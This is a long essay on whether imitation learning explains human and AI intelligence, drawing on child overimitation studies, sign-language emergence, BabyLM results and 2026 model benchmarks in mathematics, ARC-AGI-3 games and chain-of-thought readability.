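*‘Over-imitation’*, by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, describes an experiment in which Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten gave 3- and 4-year-old children and young chimpanzees a puzzle box with a treat inside. An adult opened the box with a series of actions, some of which did nothing. Both species copied the useless steps when the box was opaque. When a transparent box made it obvious which steps did nothing, the chimpanzees dropped them but the children kept copying them. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, named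 the children's behaviour overimitation.

Children often kept copying useless steps under time pressure, and even after a direct warning not to. Lyons and colleagues concluded that watching the adult had changed what the children believed about how the box worked. That explanation fits Byrnes's view quite well. A child who wants the toy and believes the tapping is necessary will tap, so the mistake is in her predictions, and her policy still follows what she wants.

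Adults can also copy useless steps, even when they can see through the box. *Social Learning in the Real-World* (Whiten, Allan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment with a transparent box placed among the games at Edinburgh Zoo. An experimenter posing as a visitor slid out a useless bolt, poked a stick several times into a hole that led nowhere, and then took a note from the box through another opening. She laughed at the note, put it back and walked away. Of 100 real visitors who had watched her and then got the note out, 84 performed some or all of the useless steps, compared with 18 of 121 visitors who had not watched her. Adults copied as much as children, and everyone said afterwards that they had not known they were in an experiment.

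This comes close to testing whether people still copy when there is no social reward, and the visitors did copy. A defender of Byrnes can reply that they wanted the note and copying was an easy way to get it, since the extra steps took only a few seconds and a stranger who had just succeeded probably knew something useful.

Social motives seem to influence how much children copy. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, tested 94 children aged 5 to 8 and found that overimitation increased with age. The older children copied a live adult more than one on video, but they also copied more when the adult did not look at them, which is hard to explain if they were trying to please the adult. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, children copied kind and unkind adults equally until they discovered that the task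 had more than one solution, and then preferred the kind adult's way. This suggests that children copy by default and start choosing between methods once they know there is more than one.

The size of all these effects is uncertain. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation*, point out that many researchers give the same score to a child who taps once and a child who taps five times. Experimenters also differ in what they say when a child asks a question, and some let children keep the reward. Hoehl and colleagues suspect that children copy more in laboratories than in daily life, because they assume that an adult who shows them something strange expects them to repeat it. They still consider this copying flexible and mostly useful.

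People can be better off copying a whole procedure without understanding it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of bitter cassava, a root that contains cyanide. Amazonian families scrape, grate, wash and boil it, and leave it for days, before eating it. A cook who skipped the steps that seemed pointless would notice nothing wrong at first, because the poisoning takes years to show.

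This weakens Byrnes's thought experiment about the imitation module. He expects a copying reflex to interfere with Alice's understanding, and it would in the case of the remark about the soup. But a learner who insists on a reason for every step of preparing cassava does worse than one who copies. The comparison with chimpanzees is also a problem for a theory that treats imitation as a minor part of human intelligence, since people copy more faithfully than chimpanzees and have built far more knowledge.

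### Gestures and sentences

Overimitation is deliberate, in that a person means to slide the bolt, but much other copying happens without people noticing. In 1999 Tanya Chartrand and John Bargh had students describe photographs with a partner who was secretly working for the experimenters. Students rubbed their faces more with a partner who rubbed her face and shook their feet more with one who shook her foot, and hardly any mentioned noticing their partner's habit.

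Sentence structure spreads in the same way. Willem Levelt and Stephanie Kelter telephoned Dutch shopkeepers and asked either "What time do you close?" or "At what time do you close?" The shopkeepers were more likely to include "at" in their answer if the question had it. Holly Branigan and colleagues (2000) found that someone who hears a phrase such as "giving the cake to the sailor" tends to describe the next picture in that order, instead of "giving the sailor the cake". The effect was about twice as strong when both descriptions used the same verb. Victor Ferreira and colleagues (2008) found the effect in people with amnesia who could hardly recognize the sentences they had heard, so it doesn't depend on deciding to reuse a remembered phrase.

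Franklin Chang, Gary Dell and Kathryn Bock (2006) explained this with a neural network that learns language by predicting each next word. When a prediction is wrong, the network adjusts the same weights it uses to produce sentences, so hearing a surprising structure makes it slightly more likely to use that structure. If people work like this, a single sentence can change a listener's later speech through prediction error alone, much as pretraining changes a language model.

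However, their network receives the message it has to express as an input separate from the part that orders the words, so prediction changes only how it expresses that message. This fits the human evidence fairly well. People pick up word order, gestures and accents from others without meaning to, but they don't start saying things that make no sense to them. Byrnes's example concerns content, where his claim has better support than it does for form.

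Harrington and colleagues (2000) measured the vowels in Queen Elizabeth II's Christmas broadcasts and found that they moved towards those of ordinary speakers in southern England between the 1950s and the 1980s. She had little obvious reason to want this. A hidden wish to fit in may have contributed, since Lakin and Chartrand (2003) found that people mimic more when they want to get along with someone. Their finding shows that motivation can increase mimicry, but not that mimicry would stop without it.

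### When copying is not held back

Psychologists can also detect copying that people suppress. Marcel Brass and colleagues asked people to lift one finger when they saw a number, while a hand on the screen lifted either the same finger or a different one. People responded more slowly when the hand lifted a different finger, even though they were supposed to ignore it. Seeing the movement had apparently made them start to prepare the same movement, which they then had to suppress.

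Some people with damage to the frontal lobes, which help control behaviour, imitate other people without being asked. François Lhermitte described patients in 1986 who copied his gestures, including strange ones. Ennio De Renzi and colleagues (1996) found such imitation in about 40% of their patients with frontal damage and seldom in patients with damage elsewhere. Many of Lhermitte's patients said they had thought they were supposed to imitate him, so the behaviour may come partly from misreading what a doctor wants. That explanation is less convincing for the patients with frontotemporal dementia whom Tatsuo Shimomura and Etsuro Mori described in 1998, some of whom kept copying after the doctor told them to stop.

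Echolalia, the repetition of other people's words, is the closest human counterpart to the model that repeats Bob's remark. Toddlers and many autistic children do it, often for a purpose. Barry Prizant and Judith Duchan (1981) studied four autistic children and identified seven uses, including taking a turn in a conversation and agreeing. A child who answers "Do you want juice?" with "want juice?" may be saying yes.

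In other cases it is hard to find any purpose in the copying. In 1968 Norman Geschwind and colleagues described a woman with brain damage from carbon monoxide. In nine years she never said anything of her own that expressed a thought, and she gave no sign of understanding speech. Her hearing and speech areas were largely intact but cut off from much of the rest of the cortex. Yet she could still repeat what people said to her, finish familiar verses when someone began them, and learn the words of new songs, all without anything that resembled a message to express.

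Together, these findings make it likely that observing an action or a phrase prepares people to produce it, and that other parts of the brain usually stop them from doing so. They don't show that the tendency is inborn, because it could come from the learned associations that Heyes describes. Evidence from newborns doesn't settle whether it is inborn either. *Does Neonatal Imitation Exist?* combined 336 measurements and found a moderate average effect, but the results varied greatly between studies, and none of 13 differences in method explained why.

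Byrnes's claim therefore needs to be narrower. What people want seems to determine which actions they copy on purpose, and it helps determine which prepared actions they carry out. They can prepare an action without wanting to, and the way they talk can probably drift gradually without it too. Byrnes could still argue that reward trained people's ability to hold back from copying.

### A language that no one taught

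In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes writes that children who grow up without grammatical language will "simply create a new grammatical language from scratch", and mentions Nicaraguan Sign Language and creoles. He says a language model trained without any grammatical language would never begin to produce it. He thinks this illustrates well why imitation is the wrong way to think about brains.

Until the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another. A special school in Managua began taking deaf children in 1977, a vocational school followed, and by 1983 the two schools had more than 400 deaf pupils. The teachers tried to teach them spoken Spanish through lip-reading, mostly without success. But the children signed to each other in the playground and on the bus, and within a few years they had a shared system of signs that grew more complex as new pupils arrived.

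Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek (2004) studied how one piece of grammar developed. They asked people to describe a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a street. Hearing Nicaraguans showed the rolling and the descent in a single gesture, just as the two happen together in the cartoon. Signers from the first group of pupils mostly did the same, using separate signs for "roll" and "descend" only about a quarter of the time. Signers who had joined later as young children used separate signs about three-quarters of the time. English and most other languages also separate the parts of an event, which lets people combine them in new ways.

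Byrnes is right about the central fact, because the younger children produced a structure that was rare in what they saw. But all the children had some input to build on. Hearing people around them gestured, and each of the first pupils arrived with "homesign", a set of gestures that a deaf child develops with her family. The younger pupils also saw years of signing by the older ones. The first pupils, who had the least input, ended up with the least developed grammar.

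A child alone creates much less of a language. Susan Goldin-Meadow and colleagues have found that homesigners put gestures in a regular order that their hearing parents don't use, so a single child contributes some structure. But deaf Nicaraguan adults who never joined the signing community still have only homesign after decades. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) found that such adults could not reliably match sets of more than three objects, although they held jobs and handled money. Several hundred children created Nicaraguan Sign Language over more than one generation of pupils.

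Creoles are weaker evidence because they developed among people who already spoke full languages, and linguists disagree about how much of their grammar children invented and how much adults carried over.

Nicaragua is therefore best compared with a group of artificial agents that need to communicate, and researchers have built many such groups. In a typical experiment, one network sees an object and sends symbols to a second network, and both get a reward if the second picks out the object. The networks do invent working codes, but Satwik Kottur and colleagues (2017) found that this reward was seldom enough to make the codes resemble language. Their agents used arbitrary symbols for whole combinations such as "blue square", and developed separate symbols for colour and shape only when the researchers restricted their vocabulary and memory.

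Fushan Li and Michael Bowling (2019) periodically replaced the listening network with an untrained one. The speaking network's code became more systematic because it had to be something a new listener could learn quickly. The Nicaraguan schools had the same kind of turnover among learners every year.

Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith (2008) studied how a language changes when each learner sees only part of it. Adults learned made-up names for 27 pictures that combined three shapes, three colours and three movements. Each person saw 14 of the names and was tested on all 27, and her answers became the next person's lesson. If the names are arbitrary, a learner can't guess the 13 she hasn't seen, and the chance that a given name survives ten learners is (14/27)^10, or about 0.1%. If each name has one part for the shape, one for the colour and one for the movement, there are only nine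 parts to learn, and 14 examples will usually contain them all. Over ten learners, the languages became more regular. When the researchers also removed names that stood for more than one picture, the languages developed parts with their own meanings.

Each person in this experiment was only trying to reproduce what she had seen, and structure arose because she had to generalize from too few examples. Imitation can thus create grammar if learners copy one another in series and each sees only part of the output. The adults already spoke a language, which must have influenced their guesses, and the networks used toy worlds with a handful of objects. No group of agents has yet produced anything as rich as Nicaraguan Sign Language. Still, Byrnes's example mostly shows the limits of a single learner with no data, and those limits also apply to a single child.

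### Counting words and tokens

People need much less language than models do. In 2017 Jill Gilkerson and colleagues published recordings from small devices that 329 American children wore all day. They found that adults speak about 12,300 words a day near a child, or 4.5 million a year. Estimates that allow for differences between families range from 2 to 7 million a year.

The table uses Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) as its example of a model because Alibaba reported training it on about 36 trillion tokens, and the makers of the leading closed models don't publish such figures. An English word is about 1.3 tokens. The table assumes that children keep hearing language at the same rate as they grow up, and that the adult has also read for an hour a day since age ten at 250 words a minute.

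| Learner | Words | Tokens | Qwen3's tokens per token of hers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year-old, low estimate | 20 million | 27 million | 1,350,000 |
| Ten-year-old, average | 45 million | 60 million | 600,000 |
| Ten-year-old, high estimate | 70 million | 93 million | 390,000 |
| Thirty-year-old who reads | 245 million | 330 million | 110,000 |

The ratio is accurate, but it compares a ten-year-old with a system that can answer questions on tax law in dozens of languages. To find out how much text a model needs to do what the child can do, researchers have to train models on about as much language as a child receives.

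### Models on a child's ration

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, invites researchers to train a model on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might encounter by age 13, or on 10 million in a smaller category. Much of the text is transcribed speech, children's books and simple articles.

The main test of grammar, BLiMP, presents pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the cats annoy Tim" and "the cats annoys Tim". A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The best entry of 2023 scored about 85% after training on 100 million words. Individual people agree with the test's answers about 89% of the time. According to the organizers, the best entries had a higher combined score on the challenge than some models trained on trillions of words. Presenting the text in order of difficulty, as parents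 are thought to do, mostly did not help.

These models had read the same text many times over, which no child does. For the third challenge, in 2025, the organizers limited training to ten passes through the text, or a billion words in all. They also added a category in which a larger model gives the learner feedback. The best entries in the text-only and feedback categories still outperformed the earlier winning methods, mainly through new architectures and training objectives.

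So a network can learn most of the grammar that BLiMP tests by prediction alone, from about as much language as a child gets. For grammar at least, the ratio of 600,000 reflects what companies choose to train on more than what imitation needs. But grammar is only a small part of what a ten-year-old knows. On tests of everyday knowledge, such as whether someone pushing a cart is behind or in front of it, most BabyLM models have scored close to chance. Unlike ten-year-olds, they also can't hold a sensible conversation.

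### What the ratio leaves out

Children take in data through sight as well as hearing. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, or about 10^14 bytes over the 16,000 hours a four-year-old has been awake. Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens, at three bytes each, also come to about 10^14 bytes, so by this measure the child has had as much data as the model.

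Counting bytes overstates what sight contributes, because what a child sees often changes little from one second to the next. Children who are born blind also learn to talk with little delay, so sight can't make up the difference for language. In the 2024 BabyLM challenge, none of the entries trained on pictures and text beat the organizers' baseline models. But seeing while listening does help in learning what words refer to. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head, together with what people said to him. It learned to match words such as "ball" and "crib" to pictures, choosing the right one of four 62% of the time.

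A child also chooses much of her own data by acting. She can drop a cup in the bath to find out whether it floats, and she can ask questions. In transcripts of four children talking with adults, Michelle Chouinard (2007) counted about 107 questions an hour, most of which asked for information. Adults keep asking questions too. Mark Dingemanse and colleagues (2015) recorded conversations in 12 languages and found that someone asked for clarification, with a "huh?" or something like it, about every 1.4 minutes. Each answer addresses what the listener failed to understand, whereas a document in a training set may not address what the model has failed to learn.

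Conversation matters even to babies who can't yet ask questions. Patricia Kuhl and colleagues (2003) had Mandarin speakers play with nine-month-old American babies for 12 sessions, and the babies learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds that English lacks. Other babies who got the same material on video did not learn to distinguish them. More data of the same kind would probably not have helped, because these babies lacked a person who responded to them.

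A fair comparison would also teach both learners the same material after their different earlier learning. Han and McClelland did this with their statements about chess players. People needed about 10 repetitions to get more than 90% right, fine-tuned models needed 35, and models that had the statements in their context needed only two. The difference between people and fine-tuned models was a factor of three or four, far smaller than 600,000. Most of the difference in data therefore seems to come from becoming a competent learner in the first place, and a child gets part of that competence from her genes.

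Pretraining has to give a network whatever people get from their genes. Tom McCoy and Thomas Griffiths (2025) tried to provide some of this separately by first training a network on many small artificial languages, which biased it towards the kinds of patterns languages have. The network could then learn a new artificial language from a handful of examples, as people can but ordinary networks can't. When they trained it on several million words of English spoken to children, the bias still helped, but only slightly.

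## What the models of 2026 do beyond human text

The largest models are trained on far more text than any child will ever hear, so the question is what they can do that nobody has written down. In July 2026, Byrnes wrote that imitation should make models competent where people have left plenty of text and concepts to learn from, and that RLVR should do so where a program can check results. If so, models should be best where they have both, as in debugging software, and worst where they have neither. He considers it an open question whether automatic checks alone could enable a model to master a field far from anything people have thought about.

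Outsiders can test this only indirectly, because the companies keep their training data and methods secret. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in September 2026, mentions years of research on pretraining, RL and alignment but not what each contributed. When Astra solves a problem, we learn that some mixture of imitation and reward was enough. We learn less from a failure, because a larger budget or a better supporting program might have changed the result.

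The second half of the prediction is especially hard to test. A benchmark needs a way to score answers, and a company can use almost any scoring method that is easy to run as a reward in training. Researchers therefore have the most data on the kinds of tasks where Byrnes expects models to do well.

### Mathematics, from known answers to open problems

Models can imitate centuries of written mathematical proofs, and programs such as Lean can check new ones. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, built its FrontierMath benchmark from difficult problems whose answers a program can check. Tier 4 is the hardest part of the benchmark. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI (September 2026), the best model solved about 5% of Tier 4 when Epoch launched it in July 2025. OpenAI gives Astra's score as 98%, or 42 of the 43 problems in Epoch's corrected set. But the people who wrote the problems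 already knew the answers, so Byrnes and his critics would both expect models to succeed on Tier 4.

Open problems are more informative, because no text contains the solution. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra had made ten advances in mathematics, including solutions to three of the hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* objected that nobody outside OpenAI could tell how often Astra had failed. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged unsuccessful attempts at other major problems, but the company did not say how many there were or how much people had guided the model.

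Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that two models already on the market, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, later proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces, so the ability was not unique to Astra. These two models had an advantage, though, because someone had already picked out, from a great many open problems, one that a model could solve.

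A month later Epoch published a benchmark that counts every failure. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom started with the 652 problems listed as open on erdosproblems.com, and Bloom chose 68 for their interest and difficulty. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It gets one try at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%.

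By 29 October, after about two months, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. The list includes solutions by people as well as by AI, with no limit on the number of attempts. The latest published knowledge cutoff of any model Epoch had tested was June 2026, before the first of these solutions, so the models are unlikely to have learned any of them in training.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unnamed, unreleased model. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and kept the results it considered significant. It sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. If each family answered one problem, the success rate would be about 9%. The true rate could be higher or lower, because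 a family may answer several problems or none of the original ones, and the count excludes results OpenAI thought minor. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the solutions to certain hard problems. They also include a claimed proof that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis would lower that bound to 1/2. Mathematicians had not confirmed these claims when OpenAI published them. An independent advisory group that the company consulted said the collection includes solutions to hundreds of open questions but did not endorse the findings.

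OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and affected the other two, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the collection, but the share with errors is probably higher, since specialists had hardly had time to read it.

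Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, which are much less likely to contain mistakes of this kind because Lean checks that the conclusion follows from the given definitions and assumptions. A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim, and Mowshowitz raised the same caution about the ten results in August. Proofs without a formal version need ordinary refereeing, which can take months or years for a major result.

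Models have now proved theorems that nobody had proved before, even if many of the manuscripts turn out to be wrong. So a system that began with imitation can go beyond existing human knowledge when proving individual theorems. This fits the prediction, because mathematics is about as rich in examples and checks as any field. We can't infer from it how the same model would do in a field that lacked examples or checks.

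### New theorems and new concepts

Byrnes's claim concerns bodies of knowledge more than single results. A mathematician who knows the field can follow an AI's proof that uses concepts she already has, which Byrnes compares to learning a stranger's name. A teenager who wants to understand the Langlands program, a network of conjectures that links number theory to other fields, needs years to learn the concepts. Mathematicians took about 200 years to create those concepts, and Byrnes says that no RLVR run has built up knowledge on that scale, as AlphaZero did for its games.

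He was thinking mainly of the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* cites the work on it as proof that AI on its own can contribute significantly to research mathematics. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution to an Erdős problem that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to it. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems.

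This was recombination, since both the problem and the branch of mathematics already existed. But a lot of admired human mathematics also applies a known method to a problem where no one expected it to work. One reader made this point to Byrnes, saying that a discovery often contains one small new idea that rearranges familiar concepts. Byrnes answered that this is true of a small enough step, but that two centuries of such steps produce something no rearrangement of the original concepts would have produced.

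He compares one training run with a whole community, and few individual mathematicians would meet the same standard. The tests also favour recombining existing ideas. Each one poses a fully stated question in existing terms and scores only the answer, so a model that invented a fruitful definition would get no credit unless it also settled the question. A better test would be whether mathematicians start using definitions from the manuscripts in their own papers. It is too early to run that test, and Mint reports that some mathematicians worry AI solutions may not be clear enough for others to build on.

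### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing whether an AI system can work out something that no text explains. Its maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, designs benchmarks that are easy for people and hard for AI systems. An agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions. It isn't told the rules, the objects or the goal, so it has to act to find out what the cells represent, what its actions do and what counts as winning.

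The score depends on how many actions the agent needs for each level. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. An agent scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

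ARC Prize keeps other games semi-private, so that companies can't simply train on them. The table gives scores on these games.

| 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

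The first row comes from Buntz (2026), *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, and the last two come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Claude Opus 5 score comes from ARC Prize's page on that model (July 2026).

A harness is the program that passes observations to the model and carries out its actions. It also determines what the model can remember. The standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every action and keeps only a record of moves and any notes the model chose to write. According to OpenAI's description in July, the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see at most about 42 grids, while a game can include hundreds of them.

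The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and summarizes old material instead of dropping it. With these two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games while writing a sixth as much text. Astra scored 96.7% in this harness even with its reasoning effort set to none. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this is 34 points above its best score in the standard harness. Keeping what it had already found out seems to have mattered much more than thinking longer about each move.

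ARC Prize told reporters that it uses one standard setup to compare companies fairly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is therefore the like-for-like figure. The adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, because human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, made further changes to the software around the model. Their harness has the model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against everything seen so far and use it to plan. They report 95.35% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, without changing its weights. ARC Prize has not verified this score, and the method reruns any game that scored below 80 and keeps the better result, which raises the score.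 Even so, one model has gone from 13% to 95% on the same games through changes in its memory and working method, so the first score was far below the limit of what a pretrained model can figure out.

People supplied the working method in that case, whereas Astra came up with more of its method alone. In the standard harness, it invented a compact notation for its notes, writing "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", for example, for a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In another setup, where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols as it discovered them.

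### What the games say about figuring things out

Byrnes believes that language models will never be able to do a kind of "figuring things out" that people can do, especially over long periods. He says he is stating this opinion without defending it. The ARC-AGI-3 results make it hard to maintain a strong version of this view, that a model can't discover anything its training text doesn't describe. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure, but found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

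The games are short, so the result doesn't rule out a weaker version of the claim. Testers attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, or about ten minutes each. Byrnes has already allowed that models might match what clever people do in a minute, but he doubts that they can match what people do over years. The games also have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most problems at work. ARC Prize itself says the result doesn't show that Astra is a general intelligence.

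Outsiders also can't rule out that OpenAI trained Astra by RL on thousands of similar puzzle games, because the company keeps its training secret. If it did, Astra would resemble the transformer in Laskin and colleagues' experiment, which had practised on many rooms and only had to find out which one it was in. The high scores that Zeng and colleagues got from older models count somewhat against this explanation, but those models were also released after ARC-AGI-3 and its public games.

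Robot control is another useful case because text doesn't contain motor commands, and a model has to connect camera images with movements. Astra's success in puzzle games did not carry over to RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, where it scored only 29.8%. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for the previous version. Anthropic says the model improved even at robot tasks it wasn't explicitly trained on. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that it also outperformed most systems built specifically for robots.

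If Anthropic's description is accurate, going from observing to acting is easier than Byrnes's film-frame example suggests. A model that knows a lot about objects may need only a suitable interface to move them. But "not explicitly trained" does not rule out related training, and a simulator provides automatic checks, so this field has at least one of Byrnes's two ingredients.

### Reasoning that people can still read

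A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. People can mostly still read these steps, which Byrnes sees as a sign of imitation learning. Pretraining on human text produces readable reasoning, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards only the result, so nothing in the reward keeps the steps readable. If RL had transformed how a model thinks, its reasoning should have drifted towards what looks to us like random words from many languages, and it has not drifted nearly that far.

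The language in which models reason has drifted a little from ordinary human text. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to RL, mixed languages in its reasoning. For the finished R1, the company added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced performance. Transcripts from OpenAI's o3, which Apollo Research and OpenAI published later that year, contain passages where words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions" appear in places where they make little sense. RL therefore seems to push reasoning somewhat away from ordinary language, but DeepSeek's added reward shows that readability also depends partly on what developers choose to reward.

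The design of the network is another reason to expect readable text. A transformer has to write down intermediate results to get through a long computation, and it can already write human language well when RL begins. Language is therefore the most convenient way to record those results, whatever the model has learned about choosing the next step. Several readers made versions of this point to Byrnes. One compared the model to a mathematician, who writes notes in ordinary words and symbols but leaves out much of what led to an insight.

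Byrnes replied that models can acquire some new ways of thinking while their reasoning stays readable, and that he was claiming only that RL can't have changed them completely. In his example, the notes of someone who has mastered the Langlands program would mean nothing to her teenage self, even the parts in plain English. This is reasonable, but learning when to use a known method can greatly improve a model's results without giving it any new words, so readable reasoning is weak evidence about how much of the model's success comes from RL.

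Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, has argued in the opposite direction, that reasoning is readable because abilities come mostly from imitation. Each argument's premise is the other's conclusion, so using them to support each other would be circular. A developer could get independent evidence by saving versions of one model throughout a long RL run and measuring each version's skill and the readability of its reasoning. If skill kept rising while the reasoning stayed equally readable, readability would be weak evidence about where the skill came from.

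Outsiders can't do this with the leading models, because the companies hide much of the reasoning. OpenAI published summaries of some of the reasoning behind the 722 manuscripts, but a summary can be readable even if the original reasoning wasn't.

### Models that stop at 1930

Researchers can train a model only on old text and see whether it makes discoveries that people have since made, instead of waiting for new ones. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This test is appealing because researchers know that the discovery was possible and roughly what evidence was enough to make it.

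The existing models are much too small for it. In December 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich announced Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion parameters and cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. They built the models mainly to study how people of each period wrote and thought. In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford described a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931.

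Researchers tested talkie, a model trained on texts written before the programming language Python was released in 1991, by putting a few example Python programs in its context and asking for new ones. It did far worse than a similar model trained on the modern web, though larger versions of talkie did better than smaller ones. Its correct answers were mostly one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, it was given a function that encoded a message by shifting letters and wrote the decoding function by replacing an addition with a subtraction. This is a very small discovery, but the model had to understand that decoding reverses encoding and apply the idea in a language it had seen only in the examples.

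Such results do not establish a limit. Qwen3 trained on about 140 times as much text as talkie, and there may not be enough surviving text from before 1931 to close the gap, so a failure at rediscovery might only mean that the model was weak. A success would need careful checking, because old collections also contain documents with wrong dates or modern introductions, and some knowledge of later events had leaked into talkie. The Erdős problems avoid such leaks, because nobody had solved them when the models were trained, but the models working on them can draw on nearly all the mathematics of the past century.

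### Learning after release

Working out a game in ten minutes is a different ability from remembering the lesson a month later. Astra keeps what it learns about a game in its context and notes, and its weights don't change. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that researchers spent years on the wrong obstacle, catastrophic interference, in which a network that learns a new task loses its skill at earlier ones. This was severe in small networks, but larger models forget less, and pretraining reduces the problem further. If it were still severe, developers couldn't put a model through pretraining, fine-tuning and RL in sequence.

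According to the essay, the remaining weakness is in cumulative learning. A mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the earlier ones better by learning it. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, but they don't reliably learn a new field as efficiently as that experience would suggest.

The simplest remedy is to give the model more to read. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking of models, lists a context of one million tokens for most of the top models in November. At the rate in Gilkerson's recordings, an American child hears that much speech in about two months. A program can also save the model's notes in files, retrieve the relevant ones and put them back into the context. Notes can cover much longer periods because they leave out most of what happened, but the model then depends on having written down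 what it later needs.

Other methods put the new material into the weights. In context distillation, the model answers questions with a document in its context. Training then adjusts the weights until the model gives the same answers without the document. This is imitation learning in which the demonstrator is the same model with more information. It works, but a separate training run for every document is slow and expensive.

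In February 2026, the Japanese company Sakana AI published Doc-to-LoRA, a shortcut for storing a document's contents in a model's weights. A LoRA is a small addition to a network's weights. For a layer with a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million in all, a LoRA of rank 8 adds the product of two thin matrices that together contain only 65,536 numbers. Sakana trained a second network to read a document and output a LoRA in a single pass. The main model could then answer questions about the document without having it in context. In a test that hid one fact in a long text, the main model retrieved the fact almost perfectly from texts more than four times as long as its context window.

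That test measures whether a method can store a hidden fact, but Byrnes doubts whether a model can think with unfamiliar concepts. A method that stores facts may or may not store a way of reasoning. It is also unclear how many such additions a model could accumulate before they interfered with one another.

Benchmarks for learning from new material are better evidence on this. For *CL-bench* (2026), researchers at Tencent and Fudan University had experts write 500 contexts, and tasks that depended on them, using material that could not have been in the models' training data, such as the laws of an invented country. Ten leading models solved 17% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 24%. The test is close to the smaller version of Byrnes's textbook experiment, and the low scores support him. However, GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, and its successors improved so quickly on ARC-AGI-3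 that its score is a poor guide to how the models of late 2026 would do.

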